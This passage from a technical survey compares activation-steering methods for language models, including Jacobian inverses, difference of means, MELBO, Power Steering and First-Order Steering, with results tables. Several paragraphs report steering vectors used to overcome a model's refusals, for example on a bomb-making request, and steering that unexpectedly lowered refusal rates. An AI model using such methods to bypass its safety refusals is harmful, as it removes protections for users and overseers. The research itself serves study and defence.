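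Divergence also doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Suppose an edit reverses a preference for "big" over "large" from 80:20 to 20:80. The divergence is 0.83 nats, but the meaning hardly changes. Lowering the probability of a correct digit from 99 to 95 per cent, with the rest going to one wrong digit, produces a divergence of only 0.025 nats. But in a calculation with 50 such digits, the chance of getting all of them right falls from 61 to 8 per cent.

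The quadratic approximation can fail badly for large edits, particularly where it predicts the smallest changes in output. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent, and an edit lowers the first token's score by 6 relative to the second's. The predicted KL divergence is 0.18 nats, but the true value is 1.55 nats, almost nine times as much, and the second token becomes the more likely one. When the starting distribution is this concentrated, its local sensitivity is a poor guide to the effect of a large edit.

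The same problem affects directions in which G is zero. For example, an output equal to x² has a slope of zero at x = 0, but a step of 3 changes it by 9. *FishBack* leaves these directions out of its formula because the quadratic approximation can't guarantee anything about their effects beyond second order. The free directions in a system like the one Tan and colleagues solved carry the same risk, because vectors that differ only along them have the same effect to first order but may have different effects at full size.

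Less disruptive edits also tend to be longer, which takes them further from the point where the approximation is accurate. If only 0.3 of an edit's length lies along the gradient, it has to be more than three times as long as a gradient step to produce the same first-order change. Some evidence suggests that the direction remains useful anyway. In small artificial models, *FishBack* could compute the least disruptive edit exactly. Its own direction had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with that edit, at step sizes typically 82 to 1,183 times the distance over which its estimate of disruption was guaranteed. Those models were far simpler than a transformer, and in real transformers Picozzi found that the advantage shrank as edits grew larger.

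An edit can be expected to preserve only the outputs included in its calculation. A metric computed for one prompt excludes all other prompts, and keeping only the 1,000 most probable tokens excludes rare words that might matter, such as a name or a warning. Averaging the metric over reference prompts helps preserve outputs on the kinds of text those prompts represent. If none of them contains code, the calculation does not penalize an edit that damages the model's ability to program. Picozzi also used the metric to limit side effects in fine-tuning. The model's predictions were preserved on the prompts measured, but separate tests of its abilities did not support any broader conclusion.

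## Comparison with difference of means and optimized vectors

In tests on verb forms, *FishBack* disturbed unrelated outputs less than both a difference of means and a trained edit did. A-LQR removed more toxicity than activation addition did. These results don't establish which kind of method to use, because the methods need different inputs and can have different objectives.

### What each method needs

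A difference of means needs texts that show a property and texts that don't. Someone who couldn't write a formula for politeness can still collect polite and rude replies. The method needs no derivatives, which helps explain why *Selective Steering* (2026) calls it the most established way to make a steering vector. Its weakness is that it captures any average difference between the two sets, so if the polite replies are also longer, the vector will partly represent length.

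Training a vector by gradient descent requires a differentiable loss. Reinforcement learning estimates the gradient from sampled outputs and their rewards, so the reward doesn't have to be differentiable and can be, for example, whether the final answer is correct. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors this way in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* and recovered a large part of the improvement in reasoning that full fine-tuning gives. Their last-layer vector worked mostly by changing the first token of the answer.

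Inverting a Jacobian requires a numerical target, such as four token scores or a later activation, but one can specify several changes at once and hold other outputs fixed.

| Method | Input | Computation | Possible targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Contrasting texts | One forward pass per text | Any property that examples can show |
| Trained vector | A loss or reward | One forward and one backward pass per text, over many steps | Anything the loss or reward measures |
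| Inverse for a few scores | Target scores | One backward pass per score, prompt and step | Chosen changes in those scores |
| Inverse of a full Jacobian | A target activation | One backward pass per output entry and example | A whole later activation |

Computing a difference of means from 20 pairs of texts takes 40 forward passes. Training a vector for 100 steps on batches of 32 texts takes 3,200 forward and 3,200 backward passes. The edits by Tan and colleagues, with 160 scores and 40 steps, take 6,400 backward passes. Fitting a linear relational embedding (LRE) to eight examples in GPT-J takes nearly 33,000 backward passes, one for each of the Jacobian's 4,096 rows in each example. Inverting a full Jacobian therefore takes by far the most computation for a single edit. But one LRE works for every pair of answers in its relation, while a trained vector must be retrained for each new target.

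### One direction for each answer

Chanin and colleagues compared inverted Jacobians directly with averaged activations. They wanted a direction for each concept, where a concept is a relation together with one of its answers, such as "located in France". They call such a direction a linear relational concept.

They first fit an LRE to five examples of the relation, spread as evenly as possible over the different answers. Hernandez and colleagues always mapped to the final activation, but this version stops a few layers after the subject's activation. It runs from layer 17 to layer 21 in Llama-2-7B and from layer 14 to layer 20 in GPT-J. If an answer has several tokens, the map predicts the average of their activations. Let h_F be this average for an example whose answer is France, and let b be the map's constant. The direction for "located in France" is then the average of

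W†(h_F − b)

over the training examples with that answer, rescaled to length one.

To change the answer from France to Germany, they edit the last token of the city's name at every layer:

h ← h + γ‖h‖(v_Germany − v_France),

where γ is 0.05 for GPT-J and 0.075 for Llama-2-7B. Editing every layer means that later positions never attend to an unedited activation at that token, which was one source of leakage in the single-layer edits. It also removes the need to search for the best layer. Without the rescaling, b would cancel out of the difference between the two directions, leaving W†(h_G − h_F), which has the same form as the edit that turned "trumpet" into "guitar".

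One baseline uses a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The direction perpendicular to that boundary serves as the concept direction. The other baseline averages the activations of all the subjects with a given answer. Its edit subtracts one average and adds another, so it is close to a difference of means. The table also includes a version of the inverse that maps to the final layer and uses only the first token of the answer, as the original LREs did. Classification accuracy is the share of subjects for which the right answer's direction has the largest dot product with the activation.

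| Source of the directions | Edit success, Llama-2-7B | Edit success, GPT-J | Classification accuracy, Llama-2-7B | Classification accuracy, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted LRE | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Inverted LRE, final layer | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Averaged activations | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The inverse outperformed the support vector machine at editing in both models, and the difference was statistically significant in all five random splits of the data. Stopping the map before the final layer improved classification but not editing.

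These scores aren't comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues, because the new answer only had to become more probable than the old one. An edit from "France" to "Germany" succeeds here if the model gives "Germany" 5 per cent, "France" 3 and "Europe" 40, although "Germany" isn't the top prediction. Chanin and colleagues also had to leave out relations in which each answer belongs to only one subject, such as countries and capitals, because there is no second subject with the same answer to test on. For GPT-J, capitals had been among the easiest answers to edit.

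Averaged activations did nearly as well as the support vector machine at classifying subjects but much worse at changing answers. An average contains everything French cities have in common, but the model may use only some of it to name the country. The inverse keeps only directions that affect the answer's activation.

Part of the gap may come from the length of the edits, though. Two perpendicular unit vectors differ by a vector of length 1.41, but two with a cosine similarity of 0.9 differ by a vector of length 0.45. The average activations for French and German cities are probably similar, since both contain whatever represents a city. If the averages were rescaled in the same way, their edits may have been much shorter than those from the inverse. The paper gives one value of γ for each model and doesn't mention tuning it for each method.

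The formulas also suggest why an LRE fitted to a single French city gives a much worse direction for France than one fitted to a single city elsewhere. With a single example s₀, whose answer has the activation h₀, the constant is b = h₀ − Ws₀. The direction for France is then proportional to

W†(h_F − h₀) + W†Ws₀.

If the example is a French city, h_F and h₀ are almost the same, so the first term is close to zero. This leaves only the part of the city's activation that the low-rank inverse keeps, which doesn't separate being French from being a city. An example from another country provides the contrast needed to separate the two. On this reading, the inverse also depends on contrasting examples, though it may need only a few.

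Like averaging, the method needs at least one example of every answer and assumes that the subject's activation holds the fact. That assumption may be wrong even when the model answers correctly. GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person with the surname Eastwood, so a correct answer may be a guess from the name, with no stored fact to edit.

### Directions that the model amplifies

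Of the directions it keeps, an inverse moves activations furthest along those that affect the output least. Power Steering (Ayyub and Strand, 2026, *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*) instead takes the Jacobian from one layer's activations to a later layer's and uses as its steering vectors the input directions that affect the later layer most.

They find these directions by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a few starting vectors by J and then by Jᵀ until the strongest directions dominate. This takes roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, few enough to try every pair in a model.

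The method needs neither contrasting prompts nor a target, so nobody knows in advance what a vector will do. Even its sign is arbitrary, because if v is a singular direction, so is −v. The user has to try the candidates and keep the useful ones.

Power Steering is a linear version of an earlier method called MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", which Mack introduced in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024). MELBO looks for a vector θ of fixed length R that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, it maximizes

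‖f(h + θ) − f(h)‖ subject to ‖θ‖ = R.

For a very short θ, the change is approximately Jθ, and the best choice is the strongest singular direction of J. For longer vectors, the model's curvature matters, so MELBO uses gradient ascent, which leads to different vectors from different random starting points.

A vector may have no effect if R is too small and may produce gibberish if R is too large. For most of the examples Mack tried, an intermediate length gave fluent text with clearly different behavior, while random vectors of that length did little more than rephrase the normal answer. One vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, made a small Qwen model reason step by step and raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11 to 63 per cent. But useful vectors can be rare. Most of the 32 vectors trained on a request for bomb-making instructions only reworded the model's refusal.

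Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering, MELBO and a difference of means on Qwen3-14B, using seven sets of questions that Anthropic wrote to test for risky tendencies in advanced AI. Power Steering and MELBO, which are both based on layer-to-layer effects, steered more strongly than the difference of means, and their vectors transferred better from one set of questions to another. Power Steering came close to MELBO on the scores of the first answer token. MELBO had a modest advantage when another language model judged the generated text, but it required much more computation.

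*Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack's 2024 follow-up to MELBO, had found that curvature mattered more. In tests of how well vectors overcame refusals on new requests, a version that accounted for all higher derivatives generalized better than the Jacobian's singular directions. The post explains that the Jacobian alone may not be enough because its singular directions are always perpendicular to each other, while the directions a model uses need not be.

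For example, suppose a later layer responds to the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), each with a separate effect of equal strength. The singular directions of this Jacobian are (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, −0.95), which are the rescaled sum and difference of the two. The stronger one, (0.95, 0.32), triggers both effects equally, and neither singular direction isolates one effect. An inverse can combine the singular directions to produce one effect alone, if the target specifies that effect.

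### Removing the most sensitive directions

Other evidence suggests that the most strongly amplified directions make steering less reliable. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how a loss curves as the steering vector changes. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to a token that signals the desired behavior, such as "I" at the start of "I can't help with that". By their account, the loss's matrix of second derivatives typically consists mostly of the pullback Fisher metric G, averaged over prompts and multiplied by the square of the steering strength. Its leading directions are therefore roughly those along which an edit changes the next-token probabilities most.

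Subtracting a difference-of-means vector's components along the 15 directions with the most curvature removed only 1 to 5 per cent of its squared length, but improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested. These covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector was meant to make the model refuse more harmful requests, but it lowered the refusal rate from 78 per cent to between 36 and 44 per cent. The cleaned vector raised the rate to between 88 and 98 per cent. Reversing the sign of the original vector didn't have the same effect, giving 68 per cent at layer 10, compared with 98 per cent for the cleaned vector.

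The calculation requires little compute. With 12 prompts and 40 iterations, each comparing gradients at two nearby points, it uses 960 gradients and takes about 40 seconds per layer on one A6000 GPU.

Azizi and colleagues also steered with the removed part alone. They describe these directions as adversarial because the model preferred the unwanted token on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. The lower scores are weak evidence for this, because some were no higher than those of random directions, which scored between 60 and 86 per cent in most conditions.

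These findings are compatible with the success of Power Steering. Moving along a strongly amplified direction changes the output a lot, and the change can be helpful or harmful. A user of Power Steering can keep the helpful candidate directions, whereas a difference of means contains each direction in whatever amount its example texts produce.

Subtracting 15 directions is also a crude version of applying an inverse. It gives those directions a weight of zero and all others a weight of one, whereas the least disruptive edit, computed with the inverse of G, shrinks the component along each direction according to that direction's sensitivity.

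A cruder linearization can help choose the layer at which to add a difference-of-means vector. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the logit lens, which treats the Jacobian as the identity, to measure how accessible a concept is to the unembedding at each layer. In a demonstration on two small models, adding a vector at the recommended layer shifted answers from London towards Paris, while adding it at the middle layer had no effect. The paper also distinguishes concepts that a difference of means can steer from those that need nonlinear methods and those that no method can steer.

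### From fine-tuning to a steering vector

Jacobians can also turn a change in a model's weights into a change in its activations. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, first fine-tune the model for each behavior with an adapter, a small set of weight changes that can be switched on or off. Let s be the strength of the adapter, with 0 for off and 1 for fully on. The activation at some layer is then a function of s, and its linearization is

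h(s) ≈ h(0) + s · ∂h/∂s.

The steering vector is the derivative ∂h/∂s, a vector in activation space, averaged over many prompts. In the simplest case, the adapter adds ΔW to a single matrix that multiplies an input x. The derivative is then ΔWx, and the steering vector is ΔW times the average input. With three behaviors, the Jacobian has three columns, one for each behavior, and adding the columns combines the behaviors without inverting anything.

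The tests used three behaviors that a model can show in any combination: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. The table gives the average percentage of outputs in which a requested behavior appeared, across requests for one, two or three behaviors. Every method edited a single layer. Linear-AcT, the best of the other methods on average, fits a linear map that moves activations towards those of texts with the behavior.

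| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-4-E2B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Order Steering, reduced curvature | 64.7 | 42.5 | 32.0 | 46.4 |
| First-Order Steering, plain | 55.4 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 42.6 |
| Linear-AcT | 25.4 | 34.3 | 31.3 | 30.3 |
| Difference of means | 24.5 | 31.6 | 26.2 | 27.4 |

Most of the method's lead comes from the Qwen model. On Gemma, it beat Linear-AcT by less than one percentage point, and on Mistral it beat the strongest alternative, ODESteer, by 3.3 points. The version in the first row adds trained correction terms to the adapters, which penalize curvature in s and variation of the derivative between prompts. It did better than the version without them, mainly on Qwen, which suggests that linearization errors had been weakening the effect.

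The adapters did far better than any vector, at 79.9 per cent. They acted at every layer and the vectors at only one, so the gap doesn't isolate what is lost through linearization. Converting an adapter to a vector also requires a fine-tuned model, which in these tests took about 10,000 generated examples per behavior. Someone who has that model and only wants the behavior could use the adapter instead.

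### Where further optimization leads

Training a vector and inverting a Jacobian can be two ways to solve the same problem. If the loss is half the squared distance between the model's output and the target output, an edit computed from one inverse is the first step of the Gauss–Newton method. Further steps correct for curvature.

With a loss of this kind, the edited activation can end up unlike those the model normally produces. Suppose a score equals x + 10 max(0, y − 5), and y always lies between −1 and 1 in ordinary text. At the starting point (0, 0), changing y slightly doesn't affect the score, so an inverse that aims to raise the score by 10 returns (10, 0). An optimizer that starts from a long enough random vector can reach the region above y = 5 and find the edit (0.6, 5.94), which also raises the score by 10 and is 40 per cent shorter. Training didn't constrain how the later layers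 respond to such a value of y, so the rest of the output might be nonsense.

A linearized inverse can't find that region because it uses only the slopes at the starting point, but it can have the same problem. If x also stays between −1 and 1 in ordinary text, the edit (10, 0) is just as unnatural. Limiting the length of an edit helps in both cases, as does testing it on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

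It is hard to say how often this happens in real models, because none of the following studies gives an inverse and a fully trained vector the same target and the same length, then compares them on long passages of text. Chanin and colleagues did not include a vector trained on the model's outputs. Ayyub and Strand compared trained vectors with the strongest singular directions, not with an inverse. Kunda and colleagues included a baseline that optimizes each edit against a small network that predicts the behavior. It reached only 12.9 per cent, but this is weak evidence about training a vector on the model itself. *FishBack* did compare its inverse with a trained edit, but only on the next token and on three changes of verb form.

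### Does a changed answer mean a changed state?

An edit can change an answer by giving the later layers a new fact to work with, such as that Miles Davis is a guitarist, or by just pushing them towards the word "guitar". Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, designed tests that separate the two.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activation at the token where it was written, without changing the text. If the edit changes the state, the model should apply the next move to the new state. It did so in 80 and 91 per cent of cases on two versions of the task, against about 2 per cent for comparable edits in other directions. When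 they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit wasn't just promoting a fixed answer.

The successful edit was a difference of means restricted to 16 dimensions. Averaging can therefore produce a vector that changes what the model uses in its computation, at least where training has given the model a clear state to edit.

Their other experiments, which used function vectors, gave different results. A function vector averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. Qwen's task was to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama's was to translate English into Spanish. They scrambled the worked examples in each prompt so that they no longer demonstrated the task, then tried to restore the right answer by editing the last token's activations. For comparison, they pasted in the activations from the unscrambled prompt at the chosen layer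 and every later one. The table shows how much of the improvement from pasting each single-layer edit achieved.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

At full strength, the function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for the correct and scrambled prompts. They can't have worked by recreating the natural activation at that layer, because that activation had almost no effect there. On Qwen, the vector's effect wasn't specific to the task, since three other directions of the same length, including the function vector of a different task, worked slightly better, at 61 to 67 per cent. On Llama, none of the comparison directions had much positive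 effect.

Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, and they edited activations only at the last token of the prompt. The model may store the task at other positions or spread it over several layers. Shih and colleagues also didn't test inverted Jacobians.

In the Miles Davis example, by contrast, replacing his activation with that of Cat Stevens does change the answer if done early enough, so an edit there could succeed by making the activation more like a guitarist's. The edit's success doesn't prove that it works this way, since it is longer than the fitted map implies and moves the activation in only a small fraction of its dimensions. A better test would be to ask a question whose answer follows from the new fact, such as how many strings his instrument has. The J-lens swap from "spider" to "ant" passed a similar test by changing the answer for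 the number of legs from 8 to 6.

### Steering methods in practical tasks

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested steering on instruction following, tool use, mathematical reasoning, shortening of reasoning and recognition of unsafe actions. Their eight baselines are the unedited model, a written instruction, a difference of means, two methods based on principal components, a linear probe, sparse autoencoder features and edits to selected attention heads. None uses a Jacobian or trains a vector on the model's outputs, so the benchmark can't rank the methods compared here, but it shows that ordinary steering is far from reliable control.

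In the instruction-following test, models had to obey a formatting rule, such as writing only in lowercase, without being told the rule. With a difference of means, three models with eight or nine billion parameters obeyed it in 26 to 38 per cent of cases. The best steering method on each model reached 28 to 39 per cent, while stating the rule in the prompt reached 90 to 96 per cent. Steering sometimes did better than prompting on other tasks, including tool use over several turns, where the best success rate was only 10.5 per cent. Steering could also damage a model's abilities. On Llama-3.1-8B, a difference of means shortened the reasoning by 19 per cent and lowered accuracy from 51 to 31 per cent.

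No steering method ever made a model end its response with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!". A constant vector pushes in the same direction at every token, but this rule requires a different push for each word of the sentence and none before it. An edit recomputed for each token could supply these pushes, but someone who already knows the next token can insert it directly, without an edit.
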